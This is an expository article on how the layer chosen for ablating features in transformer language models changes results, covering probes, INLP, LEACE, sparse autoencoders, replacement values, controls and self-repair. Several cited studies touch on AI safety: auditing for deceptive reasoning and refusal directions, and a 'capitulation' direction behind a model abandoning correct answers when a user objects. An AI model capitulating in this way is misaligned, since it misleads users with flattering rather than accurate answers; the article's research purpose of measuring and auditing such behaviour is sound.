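# How the choice of layer changes the results of ablating features in language models

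## What layers, features and ablations are

A language model computes its output in a series of similar processing steps called layers. To learn what the model uses along the way, researchers can delete something from its internal state while it runs and measure what it can no longer do. This deletion is called an ablation, and its result depends on the layer where they make it.

A researcher might delete "language" from a 28-layer model, removing whatever marks a question as Thai rather than French, and then use arithmetic problems to test whether the model can still reason. If the deletion is at layer 5, little may change. At layer 15, the model may solve slightly more problems than before, and at layer 27, it may solve them but answer in English. The results can differ within one model because the deletion happens at a different stage of the computation each time. After layer 5, another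 23 layers still have to run, and some of them can restore part of what was removed, an effect known as self-repair. After layer 27, only one layer is left, and the internal state by then largely concerns the next word of the output.

*When Less Language is More* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind on ten open models in eleven languages. The researchers varied the layer at which the removal began. Accuracy on school mathematics improved for most starting layers, but removal in the upper layers sharply reduced the share of answers in the language of the question.

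The choice of layer matters because ablation is a standard basis for claims that a model does or does not depend on some feature. Safety researchers want to make such claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internals of models, argues that behavioural tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one, and that an apparent detection of deceptive reasoning needs a targeted intervention to rule out a false alarm. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) likewise advises safety auditors to intervene on a model rather than rely only on classifiers that read its internal state. An auditor who deletes a feature at an unsuitable layer and sees no effect may wrongly conclude that the model does not depend on it.

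### From tokens to token scores

The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In the 32-layer model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers. Every layer then adds something to the vector at each token position. This running vector is called the residual stream. In the usual account, given by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the residual stream does no processing itself, and all layers communicate through it.

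A layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something from an earlier noun. The MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is there; Barez and colleagues add that it often retrieves factual knowledge. With $h_{\ell}$ for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, one layer computes

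$$h'_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_{\ell}(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_{\ell} = h'_{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}_{\ell}(h'_{\ell}).$$

Each layer adds its outputs to the residual stream, so the stream after layer 15 is the original token vector plus fifteen attention outputs and fifteen MLP outputs. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists in the stream unless another layer actively deletes it. Removing a feature from the stream after layer 15 therefore removes everything the first fifteen layers contributed to that feature, but layers 16 to 28 can add it again.

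The equations leave out normalization. The model rescales the vector to a standard size before each part takes it as input, and again after the last layer. As *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) describes, a matrix then projects the normalized sum of all the outputs into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. Because the scaling factor depends on the whole vector, deleting one component also changes, usually slightly, how much the rest of the vector counts.

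In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Only the last position therefore has access to the entire input, and its scores determine the next token. Many studies find or delete features there for these reasons. To write a whole answer, the model appends each new token to the input and runs again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the layers.

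Models have different numbers of layers, so layer numbers are hard to compare across models. Researchers often use depth instead, which is the layer number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 15 is at a depth of about 0.54 in a 28-layer model and about 0.19 in an 80-layer model.

### Features, and how to delete them

A model's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Most terms used in ablation studies describe where in the activations a property is located.

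| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | A property of the input or of the computation that the activations represent | "This text is French" |
| Neuron | A single unit, usually inside an MLP part | A unit with a high value at the word "blue" and a value near zero elsewhere |
| Direction | One axis in activation space that carries a feature | The line from the average vector of English questions to that of French questions |
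| Subspace | A set of such axes | The several axes that together tell eleven languages apart |
| Probe | A simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a feature from the activations of one layer | A classifier that sorts the vectors after layer 15 into "French" and "not French" |
| Ablation | The removal of a feature, unit or layer during the forward pass, with a measurement of the change in behaviour | Setting every vector to zero along the English–French line, then counting correct answers |

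Papers use the word "feature" more loosely than the table does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that they apply it to single neurons, to directions and to components of larger circuits, and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Researchers initially favoured neurons, but many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated, so deleting one can disturb several things at once. This is a large part of why the field moved to directions and subspaces. Barez and colleagues also require more of a feature than detection by a probe. Its activation must predict the concept, and changing it must change the associated behaviour. Even a direction that meets both conditions may be only one of several places where the model represents that concept.

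A probe tests whether information is present, and ablation tests whether the model uses it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if deleting a feature destroys a behaviour, the feature was necessary under the tested conditions, but on other texts a different feature might compensate. Steering, the opposite intervention, adds a direction to the activations and can show that the direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour in some context. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims about model internals, lists two more assumptions that an ablation study needs but cannot take for granted: the deletion must remove the full content of the target concept, and the measured score must reflect the property that the researcher cares about.

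Ablations vary widely in size. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) removed entire layers, so the residual stream passed unchanged from the layer before to the layer after. Ablating a single direction removes far less, only one dimension out of thousands. Any ablation disturbs the model somewhat, so a careful study includes a matched random control, which ablates the same number of random directions or units at the same layer. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), deleting the direction under study reduced the number of responses that "derailed" from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 in one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Deleting a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, which suggests that the larger drops did not come merely from disturbing the model.

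### Three choices in one experiment

Reports of ablations often name a single layer, as in "we ablated the feature at layer 15", but the researcher has made three choices of layer, which can be different.

The measurement layer is the layer whose activations the researcher uses to find the feature. The removal layer, or set of layers, is where the researcher deletes the feature while the model runs. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, researchers took the direction from layer 40 of an 80-layer model and deleted it at all 80 layers, on the grounds that later layers could write the component back after a deletion at only one. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) justifies this practice by stating that components at all layers share one stream, so a researcher may analyse a direction as global even though it comes from one layer's activations. This assumption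 can fail, because even though layer 70 can use what layer 5 wrote to the shared stream, "French" may not lie along the same axis at both layers.

A probe and a deletion at the same layer number may still act on different vectors. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) requires both to act on the residual stream just after a given layer and before any final normalization. Software does not always return this vector. In Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, each block returns its own output and the earlier stream separately. A researcher who saves only the stream gets the vector from one block earlier, and the error is 31% of the vector's length in the middle of the stack and over 90% at either end.

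The remaining decision is how to measure the effect. Some studies measure it in the model's predictions for existing text. *LangFIR* (2026), for instance, deletes two language-specific features at a time in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, and records the change in next-token loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts each token. Other studies compare the logits of two candidate tokens, and others have the model write a full answer and mark it right or wrong.

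These measures can give different results for the same deletion. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) tested GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on incomplete sentences that mention two people, where the next word should be the name of the one who receives something. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct one layer's activations as a sum of a few learned features. Deleting fifteen of them at layer 9 lowered the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name from 3.71 to 3.33. The model still chose the right name in 98% of cases, because that name had started with a much higher logit than the wrong one. The features' contribution to the answer therefore shows up in the logit difference but barely in accuracy.

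A hypothetical study shows how each decision can change the result by itself. A 28-layer model is given 100 school math problems in Thai, solves 60 of them and always answers in Thai. The researcher finds the axis that separates Thai from English at layer 15, deletes it there and counts 63 correct answers. The researcher might conclude that language slightly hinders reasoning.

The researcher can reach different conclusions about the same model by changing where the axis comes from, where it is deleted or what is measured. If an axis taken from layer 5 mostly reflects Thai script, it may barely overlap with whatever separates the languages at layer 15. Deleting it at layer 15 then removes almost nothing, the count stays at 60, and language looks irrelevant. If the axis comes from layer 15 but is deleted at layer 27, some answers break off in a jumble of Thai and English, the count falls to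 45, and language looks necessary. If the researcher returns to the original deletion at layer 15 but measures next-token loss on Thai newspaper articles, the loss rises steeply and layer 15 appears vital to Thai.

Counting correct answers also doesn't show whether they are in the language of the question. Of the 63 correct answers in the first version, 30 might have been in English. Two further measures can detect this. Response-language fidelity is the share of answers in the language of the question, and joint accuracy is the share that are both correct and in that language. Joint accuracy would then be 33 out of 100, a loss of 27 rather than the apparent gain of three.

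### What "language" and "reasoning" stand for

The word "language" has several senses in this literature, and an ablation usually targets only one of them. Zhao and colleagues target language identity, such as whether a text is French or Thai. They average the activations for each language and remove the axes along which the averages differ. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) is about linguistic competence, the command of grammar and word meaning. It deletes candidate features for grammatical violations layer by layer and checks whether this affects ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* is about the language of the output, a third sense, and traces how a trigger in the input makes a model switch languages.

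Even an unaltered model can correctly answer questions in a language without replying in that language. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, solved about 80% of mathematics problems across eleven languages in its "thinking" mode, but its output matched the language of the question only 27% of the time.

The distinction also limits what a study of language identity can prove. Zhao and colleagues base their hypothesis on neuroscientists' finding that the brain's language network stays largely inactive while people reason. That finding is about competence, because the network is responsible for comprehension and production. A model that no longer distinguishes Thai from French must still understand a problem to solve it, so its success does not show that reasoning is possible without comprehension.

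"Reasoning" needs similar care, since researchers measure it only through particular tasks. The most common is school mathematics, usually short word problems with a numerical answer. Logic tasks ask what follows from a set of premises, and commonsense tasks ask, for example, which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. Zhao and colleagues use mathematical and commonsense tasks and add multiple-choice exam questions, where recall of facts may account for much of the score. Jiang trains models to track whether a string of ones and zeros has so far contained an odd or even number of ones, which takes step-by-step computation but no natural language. A pronoun puzzle depends on the exact wording of a sentence, so there is little reason to expect the same deletion at the same layer to affect both tasks alike.

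## How a feature is located and removed at a chosen layer

To delete a feature, a researcher first has to find it in one layer's activations, usually as a direction or a set of units. Several methods do this, and they can give different answers at the same layer. As a simplified example, suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, and a researcher runs a model on equal numbers of French and English questions and saves the vectors after layer 15. The French vectors average (2.6, 1.8), the English vectors average (1.4, 0.2), and the overall average is (2, 1).

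### Directions from labelled examples

The most direct method subtracts one average from the other. With $\bar h_{\ell}^{\mathrm{Fr}}$ and $\bar h_{\ell}^{\mathrm{En}}$ for the two averages at layer $\ell$,

$$d_{\ell} = \bar h_{\ell}^{\mathrm{Fr}} - \bar h_{\ell}^{\mathrm{En}}, \qquad u_{\ell} = \frac{d_{\ell}}{\lVert d_{\ell} \rVert}.$$

Here $d$ is (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, so the unit direction $u$ is (0.6, 0.8). Computing this difference of class means requires only labelled vectors from comparable token positions. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method also assumes the model represents the concept in the same way everywhere. But activations often form clusters. If French recipes differ from English recipes along one axis and French contracts differ from English contracts along another, the average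 direction fits neither pair well.

The simplicity of the difference of means is an advantage when there are few examples. *From Behavior to Mechanism* fitted directions separately on two halves of a prompt set, with 50 prompts in each half, in a model whose vectors have 8,192 numbers. The two difference-of-means directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from a regularized regression on the same prompts had a similarity of 0.29 and were no better on average at separating new prompts.

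Another direction to remove is the weight vector $w$ of a linear probe, which computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ and predicts "French" if the score is above zero. Training adjusts $w$ to make good predictions, so the probe gives less weight to axes that vary a lot for unrelated reasons. If the activations in the example have a variance of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them, the best $w$ points along roughly (0.18, 0.98) rather than (0.6, 0.8). This $w$ predicts well but is a poor direction to remove, because removing the component along it still leaves the French and English averages 0.88 apart, and a new probe can use that gap.

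Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced, deals with this by repetition:

1. Fit a linear classifier with weights $W$ to predict the feature.
2. Project every vector onto the nullspace of $W$, which deletes all the directions that the classifier used.
3. Fit a new classifier on the projected vectors and project again.
4. Stop when no classifier does better than always guessing the most common class.

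Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on gender in GloVe, an older type of representation with one fixed vector per word. At first, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly, but after 35 rounds its accuracy was 49.3%. A small nonlinear network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy, so the vectors still contained gender information that linear classifiers could not detect.

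Repetition can also delete far more than the feature. In the two-dimensional example, a second round would remove the only remaining axis. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) repeated the gender experiments with one projection along the class means. This single projection prevented linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as the 35 rounds had, and it changed the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words less.

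*LEACE* (2023) contains a theorem that explains why one projection can be enough. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean. Deleting $u$ from the example moves both averages to (0.8, −0.6), so they coincide after one step. Many other edits would also equalize the means, and the paper derives the one that changes the activations least on average, least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE:

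$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W (h - \mu).$$

In this formula, $\mu$ is the mean of the layer's activations and $W$ is now a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels after this rescaling, and $W^{+}$ reverses the rescaling. A question with the vector (3, 1) deviates from the mean by (1, 0), which lies entirely along the noisy first axis. Because much of the variation along that axis is noise, LEACE subtracts only 0.21 times $u$ and returns (2.88, 0.84).

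LEACE requires the mean and covariance matrix of the layer's activations and their covariance with the labels, which is more than the other methods need. The experiments on large models estimated these statistics from about four million tokens. LEACE guarantees only that linear classifiers cannot detect the feature, and this holds only for the distribution used to fit the formula.

The choice of method can determine whether an experiment finds an effect. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) removed three grammatical properties from BERT, a language model that predicts words from the context on both sides. They compared INLP, LEACE and mean projection, which deletes, for each class, the direction from the mean of that class to the mean of all the others. The unmodified model predicted 94% of words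 correctly. The table gives the accuracy after each removal and, in brackets, the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 9% (random 5%) | 79% (random 94%) | 87% (random 94%) |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | 15% (random 5%) | 65% (random 94%) | 71% (random 94%) |
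| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | 73% (random 90%) | 87% (random 94%) | 90% (random 94%) |

INLP required 779 projections to remove grammatical relations, while the other two methods required 41. In the first two rows, random deletion did more damage than INLP, so the collapse is not evidence about the role of grammar. The estimated importance of grammatical relations for word prediction ranges from 7 to 85 percentage points, depending only on the removal method.

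The removal method can also change which layer appears to matter. *LEACE* reports removing part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT at a time. INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions per layer, had its largest effect at layer 6. When LEACE was used instead, deleting only 17 dimensions per layer, accuracy hardly changed before layer 8 and fell most at layer 11. The INLP results alone would suggest that the model uses part of speech mainly in its middle layers, but the peak at layer 6 may largely reflect the loss of other information deleted along with part of speech.

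### Learned features, single units and gradients

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides candidate features without labels. It approximates a layer's vector as a sum of learned directions $d_i$, each multiplied by an activation $f_i(h)$ that is zero for most inputs:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i.$$

To delete feature $i$, the researcher subtracts $f_i(h)\, d_i$ from the original vector, because replacing that vector with the SAE's reconstruction minus the feature would also discard everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Before doing this, the researcher must identify which of many thousands of features represent French, for instance by comparing their activations on French and other texts.

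Each layer needs its own trained SAE, which complicates sweeps across layers. Feature 512 at layer 15 has no particular relation to feature 512 at layer 16, so the researcher has to match features across layers or select them anew at each one. Barez and colleagues list several known failures of SAEs, including duplicated features, features that split one concept between them, and features that change with the random seed of the training run. If two features each carry half of the concept "French" at one layer and a single feature carries all of it at the next, deleting the best match at each layer removes half of the concept at the first layer and all of it at the second. Crosscoders, a variant of SAEs that learns features across several layers at once, address the matching problem.

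Contrast localizers select units instead of directions. The approach comes from neuroscience, where researchers find language areas by comparing brain activity during, say, reading sentences and reading lists of meaningless words. For each unit $j$, the researcher compares the average activation on the two kinds of stimulus and divides by the uncertainty of the difference:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar a_j - \bar b_j}{\sqrt{s_{a,j}^2/n_a + s_{b,j}^2/n_b}}.$$

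Here $\bar a_j$ and $\bar b_j$ are the averages, $s^2$ the variances and $n$ the numbers of stimuli. The units with the highest scores, perhaps the top 1%, count as selective for the first kind. The researcher can rank units within each layer or across the whole model. A model-wide ranking might take 500 units from layer 20 and 5 from layer 3, so deleting them would mostly test layer 20.

The methods so far search for units or directions that correlate with a label. Attribution patching instead estimates which activations affect the output. It needs two inputs that differ in the feature and align token by token, such as the same question about Paris and about Rome, and a numerical measure $M$ of the output, such as the logit difference between two answers. The estimated effect of replacing an activation from the first input with its counterpart from the second is

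$$\Delta M \approx (h_{\text{second}} - h_{\text{first}}) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}.$$

If the activation changes from (3, 1) to (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimated change in the output is (−2)(0.5) + (−1)(−0.2), or −0.8. One run on each input and one backward pass give such estimates for every layer and unit, whereas actually replacing the activations takes a separate run for each. The estimate is exact only if the output changes linearly with the activation, so it can miss a component whose effect appears only after a large change. Researchers therefore usually confirm the top candidates by actual replacement.

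A related shortcut scores each component by how much it writes along a chosen direction at a chosen readout layer. Where a mechanism appears to be located can depend heavily on that layer. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) used the method to look for components that help a model base its answers on a supplied text. It selected components in layers 19 to 21 when the readout was at layer 21, and in layers 10 to 15 when the readout was at layer 15.

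### What replaces the feature

A vector always has some value along every direction, so a deletion has to set that value to something. The common options for a unit direction $u$ fit one formula:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u + c\,u.$$

Setting $c$ to zero gives the standard projection. Setting it to the average of $h \cdot u$ over a dataset gives mean replacement, and copying the value from another input gives counterfactual replacement. For the French question with $h$ = (3, 1) and $u$ = (0.6, 0.8), the value along $u$ is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The standard projection changes this value to 0, and mean replacement changes it to the dataset mean of 2.0. Counterfactual replacement uses the value from another input, such as an English question, which might be 1.2.

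| Replacement | Value along $u$ afterwards | Resulting vector | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | (1.44, −1.08) | 2.6 |
| Dataset mean | 2.0 | (2.64, 0.52) | 0.6 |
| Value from an English question | 1.2 | (2.16, −0.12) | 1.4 |

The average along $u$ is 3.0 for French and 1.0 for English, so setting the value to zero by projection moves the question past the English average to a value that may never occur in normal operation. Zero and mean replacement erase the same information, since both give every question the same value along $u$, but their results differ by a constant shift of 2.0. If a model fails after zeroing but works after mean replacement, the shift caused the failure, not the loss of the language distinction.

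This matters for any layer sweep, because the mean along $u$ differs between layers. Suppose the English and French averages are 1 and 3 at layer 5, and 19 and 21 at layer 25. The languages are equally far apart at both layers, but zeroing subtracts about 2 from a typical vector's component along $u$ at layer 5 and about 20 at layer 25. Mean replacement changes it by about 1 at either layer. In a sweep with zero-projection, the size of the change therefore varies by layer, and an effect that rises across layers may reflect only growth in the mean. Comparing against random directions at the same layer does not correct for this, since the layer's mean usually has only a small component along any of them. Researchers can check for the problem by reporting the average size of the change at each layer as a share of the vector's length.

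A weakness of mean replacement is that the mean depends on the dataset. If nine in ten questions were English, the mean along $u$ would be 1.2 instead of 2.0. The deletion would then barely change the activations for English questions, but would move those for French questions most of the way to the English value.

Counterfactual replacement gives the model the wrong information about language instead of none, and so tests whether the model acts on it. A researcher can swap either the value along one direction or the entire vector. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied a binary feature that truth probes are supposed to detect. Swapping the whole residual vector flipped the model's answer every time, while the proposed direction had a weaker or less consistent effect. The whole-vector swap shows that the information passes through that layer, but it can't identify which direction carries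 it.

The same three replacements can be used for neurons and attention outputs. Setting a normally inactive neuron to zero changes little, but doing the same to a unit whose activation stays around 5 on all inputs may disrupt later layers, even if the unit carries no information about the input.

### One layer, several layers or all of them

Deleting a feature from the residual stream at a single layer tests whether the rest of the model needs the feature and cannot replace it. Only repeating this test at each layer separately shows how the effect varies with depth. If a deletion has no effect, the result is hard to interpret. The model may not use the feature, it may have finished using it before that layer, or a later layer may write it again. If the researcher deletes the feature only at the last token position, attention can also copy it back from earlier positions.

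Deleting a feature at every layer in a band, such as layers 15 to 20, prevents those layers from restoring it. This tests whether the model depends on the feature during that part of the computation, although layer 21 can still write it again. Bands must have the same number of layers to be comparable, because ten deletions disturb a model more than three. Experiments that delete from a variable starting layer onwards are therefore harder to interpret, since an earlier start also means more deletions.

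Deleting a direction at every layer tests whether the behaviour needs it at any point. *From Behavior to Mechanism* did this in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with a direction from layer 40. The behaviour was "derailing", meaning asking for clarification instead of answering. The direction was the difference between the average activations for prompts that derailed the model and for prompts that did not, taken at the last token of the prompt.

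The deletion cut the number of derailed responses by more than half. In the first half of the prompts, 14 responses stopped derailing and two started; in the second half, 18 stopped and none started. Deleting a random direction left the number of derailed responses almost unchanged, even though it changed the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 responses.

The result is good evidence that the behaviour depends on this direction, but it doesn't show which layer matters. Layer 40 is only where the direction was measured, and the important deletion might have been at layer 38 or layer 70. A second experiment in the study comes closer to locating the effect. Adding the direction at layer 40 alone, at increasing strengths, raised the share of derailed responses to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the share to zero, so the layers after 40 respond to it.

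An alternative is to fit the deletion separately at every layer. *LEACE* describes this procedure, called concept scrubbing. The researcher fits LEACE at the first layer, applies it, runs the changed activations through the next layer, fits LEACE again on the result, and continues to the last layer. The layers are fitted in order because a deletion at layer 1 changes the activations at layer 2, so a formula fitted to layer 2 of the unmodified model may no longer erase the concept there.

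The paper used concept scrubbing to remove part-of-speech information from seven open models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. A cruder method that ignores correlations between activations raised the error to 3.24. That is worse than the 2.90 from predicting tokens by their overall frequency, which again suggests that the method destroyed much more than part-of-speech information.

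| Where the researcher deletes | What the experiment tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Whether later layers need what the stream holds there | Whether they restored it |
| A band of layers | Whether the model needs the feature during that stretch | Which layer in the band matters, and whether later ones restored it |
| All layers, one fixed direction | Whether the behaviour needs this direction anywhere | Where, and whether the direction means the same throughout |
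| All layers, refitted at each | Whether the behaviour needs the linearly readable feature anywhere | Where |

### Controls

The standard control is a matched random deletion, which removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this control to INLP and counted a property as used by the model only if the targeted deletion did more damage than the random one.

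Random directions are a weak control for deleting a single direction. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) compared each concept direction with ten random directions, across 472 combinations of concept and model, and found that deleting the concept direction reduced the separation between classes at over 2,500 times the median rate for random directions. Much of this ratio follows from geometry. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/4,096 of the squared length of any given vector, so deleting it removes almost nothing. A fairer comparison would use directions whose deletion changes the activations about as much as deleting the targeted one does.

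Comparing an ablation with a single random set of components is often not enough. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* selected components with the readout method, and deleting them reduced the signal under study by 0.174. Deleting 100 random sets of matched components, one set at a time, reduced it by an average of 0.141, with a standard deviation of 0.108, so the selected set's effect was not unusual. It could have looked important if the paper had compared it with only one random set whose effect happened to be near zero. Deleting a separate group of attention heads reduced the signal by 0.638, more than deleting any of the 100 random sets did.

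Researchers also have to confirm that the deletion worked. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, the same procedure worked much better at layer 32 than at layer 24. After deletion at layer 32, new classifiers trained to detect the feature scored 0.59 to 0.61 in most settings, close to the 0.58 for a control with shuffled labels. After deletion at layer 24, they still scored 0.91 to 1.00. An unchanged answer after the layer-24 deletion therefore doesn't show that the model can do without the feature, and the paper calls its ablation result uninterpretable rather than negative. Jiang bases an entire argument on refitting the probe after each deletion.

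Elazar and colleagues also check whether deleting a property damages other information. After the deletion, they supply the property's true labels as extra input and retrain the final prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing property can explain the drop in accuracy. In the BERT comparison by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, accuracy on grammatical relations recovered to about 97% after mean projection or LEACE, but only to 87% after INLP.

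Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, looked for a direction behind capitulation, where a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They scored each direction on held-out questions using AUROC, the probability that a case of capitulation scores higher than a case without it. Chance is 0.5, and they set a minimum of 0.70 in advance. A direction rejected for falling below that minimum can serve as a negative control. The direction in Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.778. Deleting it at all layers reduced the share of correct answers that the model reversed from 17.8% to 13.0%, a drop of 4.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 8.3).

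As a control, they deleted a direction that had failed with a score of 0.632. The rate changed by −2.1 points, with an interval from −5.9 to +2.1, and they concluded that deletion by itself does not change the behaviour. This control is weaker than it appears, because the rejected direction came from a different and much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the interval includes the 4.8-point drop that the control was supposed to rule out. Llama-3.1-8B provides better evidence. Its direction narrowly passed at 0.710, and deleting it changed the rate by +1.4 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +4.8, although 13% of responses degenerated into repetition with or without the deletion. A closer control would delete a rejected direction from Qwen2.5-7B itself, perhaps one fitted at a layer where the score was low.

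A researcher who tries 80 layers and reports the best one will find a good score by chance, even if no layer carries the feature. Aamir and Bin Adil show the same problem with attention heads. The best of the 336 heads in their smallest model scored 0.742, but with shuffled labels the best head also reached that score in about one run in twenty. To guard against this, researchers can fit the direction on one part of the data, choose the layer on another, and measure the effect of the deletion on a third. A fixed rule for choosing the layer also limits the researcher's freedom. Jiang, for instance, always chooses the earliest layer whose probe accuracy is within half a point of the maximum.

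*From Behavior to Mechanism* only partly meets this standard. It fitted each direction on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, but it chose layer 40 after a probe sweep over all 100 prompts, including the test prompts. The harm is probably small, because probe accuracy was nearly flat from layer 36 to layer 76 and many other layers would have qualified. If accuracy had peaked sharply at one layer, choosing the layer this way could have inflated the result considerably.

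## Why the same removal has different effects at different depths

When a researcher deletes a feature at one layer, later layers may write it again, or the model may already have copied it to a place the deletion doesn't reach. Either can determine the result of a layer sweep, which repeats the same deletion at each layer in turn. Two networks small enough to calculate by hand show how this happens.

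### Two toy networks

The first network has three layers, and its stream consists of two numbers, $a$ and $b$. Both are 1 after layer 1. Layers 2 and 3 each add half of $b$ to $a$, so $a$ grows to 1.5 and then to 2. The output is the final value of $a$.

The effect of removing $a$ rises with depth because fewer layers remain to write it again. If a researcher sets $a$ to zero after layer 1, layers 2 and 3 still add 0.5 each, so the output is 1 instead of 2, a loss of 50%. If $a$ is set to zero after layer 2, only layer 3 adds to it, so the output is 0.5 and the loss is 75%. After layer 3, no layers remain to restore $a$, and the loss is 100%.

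Deleting $b$ from the same network gives the opposite trend. The loss is 50% when $b$ is deleted after layer 1 and 25% when it is deleted after layer 2. Deleting it after layer 3 causes no loss because no later step uses $b$.

The second network copies a feature instead of rewriting it. After layer 1, $a$ is 1 and a third number, $c$, is 0. Layer 2 adds $a$ to $c$, and the output is $c$. Deleting $a$ after layer 1 destroys the output, but deleting it after layer 2 changes nothing, because $c$ already holds the copy. In the unmodified network, a probe after layer 2 would still read $a$ perfectly. A researcher who deleted $a$ only at that layer might wrongly conclude that the network never uses it. Researchers have measured similar gaps in trained models.

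| Network | Number deleted | Loss after layer 1 | Loss after layer 2 | Loss after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | $a$ | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Rewriting | $b$ | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Copying | $a$ | 100% | 0% | (no such layer) |
| Copying | $c$ | 0% | 100% | (no such layer) |

The shape of a sweep therefore reflects where the network writes, copies and reads a feature. It does not measure how much of a single quantity, "importance", the feature has at each layer. The losses in the first row add up to 225%, so they cannot be each layer's share of one total.

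In the same language model, deleting a feature can matter less with depth at some token positions and more at others. For example, early layers might represent "Thai" at the positions of the question's words, attention might copy it to the last position around layer 12, and later layers might strengthen it there. Deleting "Thai" at the question's positions would then matter less after layer 12, while deleting it at the last position would matter more.

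### Redundancy

A network can also represent the same feature in several places. For example, if the output is the larger of two numbers and both are 1, the output stays at 1 unless both are set to 0. Ablating them one at a time would therefore suggest that neither matters.

The number of copies of a feature in the residual stream can change with depth. Suppose that layers 8, 14 and 20 each write "Thai" along a different axis, and that each can compute it from the script of the question. Deleting the first axis after layer 10 removes the only copy in the stream, but layers 14 and 20 will still write theirs. Deleting it after layer 22 leaves two copies in place. Neither deletion does much damage, even though the model may need the feature throughout.

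The architecture favours redundancy because the residual stream carries every layer's output forward, so information can pass through a layer or skip it. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier research on image classifiers with this design, which found that they behave like collections of shallower networks, with mostly short effective paths and layers that often do not depend on one another.

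Rushing and Nanda (2024) give a more specific account in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They suggest that for some tasks, several attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention part, can do the same job. The earliest head does it and writes a signal that the job is done, so the later ones stay inactive. If a researcher ablates the earliest head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead.

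Some of Rushing and Nanda's evidence comes from GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right one of two names. "Name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. "Backup name mover" heads in later layers had seemed to do so only after an ablation. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backup heads began to copy names as well. The backup heads also copied names in some ordinary text without any ablation.

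Rushing and Nanda call the account speculative and list evidence against it. Induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, do not seem to have backups, although this observation is anecdotal. If redundancy differs this much between functions, we can infer little from a sweep for one feature about how another would respond at the same layers.

### Growth of the stream and normalization

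The norm, or length, of the residual stream vector usually grows with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, measured it after each layer in a range of models. In the 48-layer GPT2-XL, the norm grew by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, a nearly fivefold increase. Most of the other models also had long stretches of exponential growth, but in some EleutherAI models the norm fell instead. The norm at the first token position often followed a different curve.

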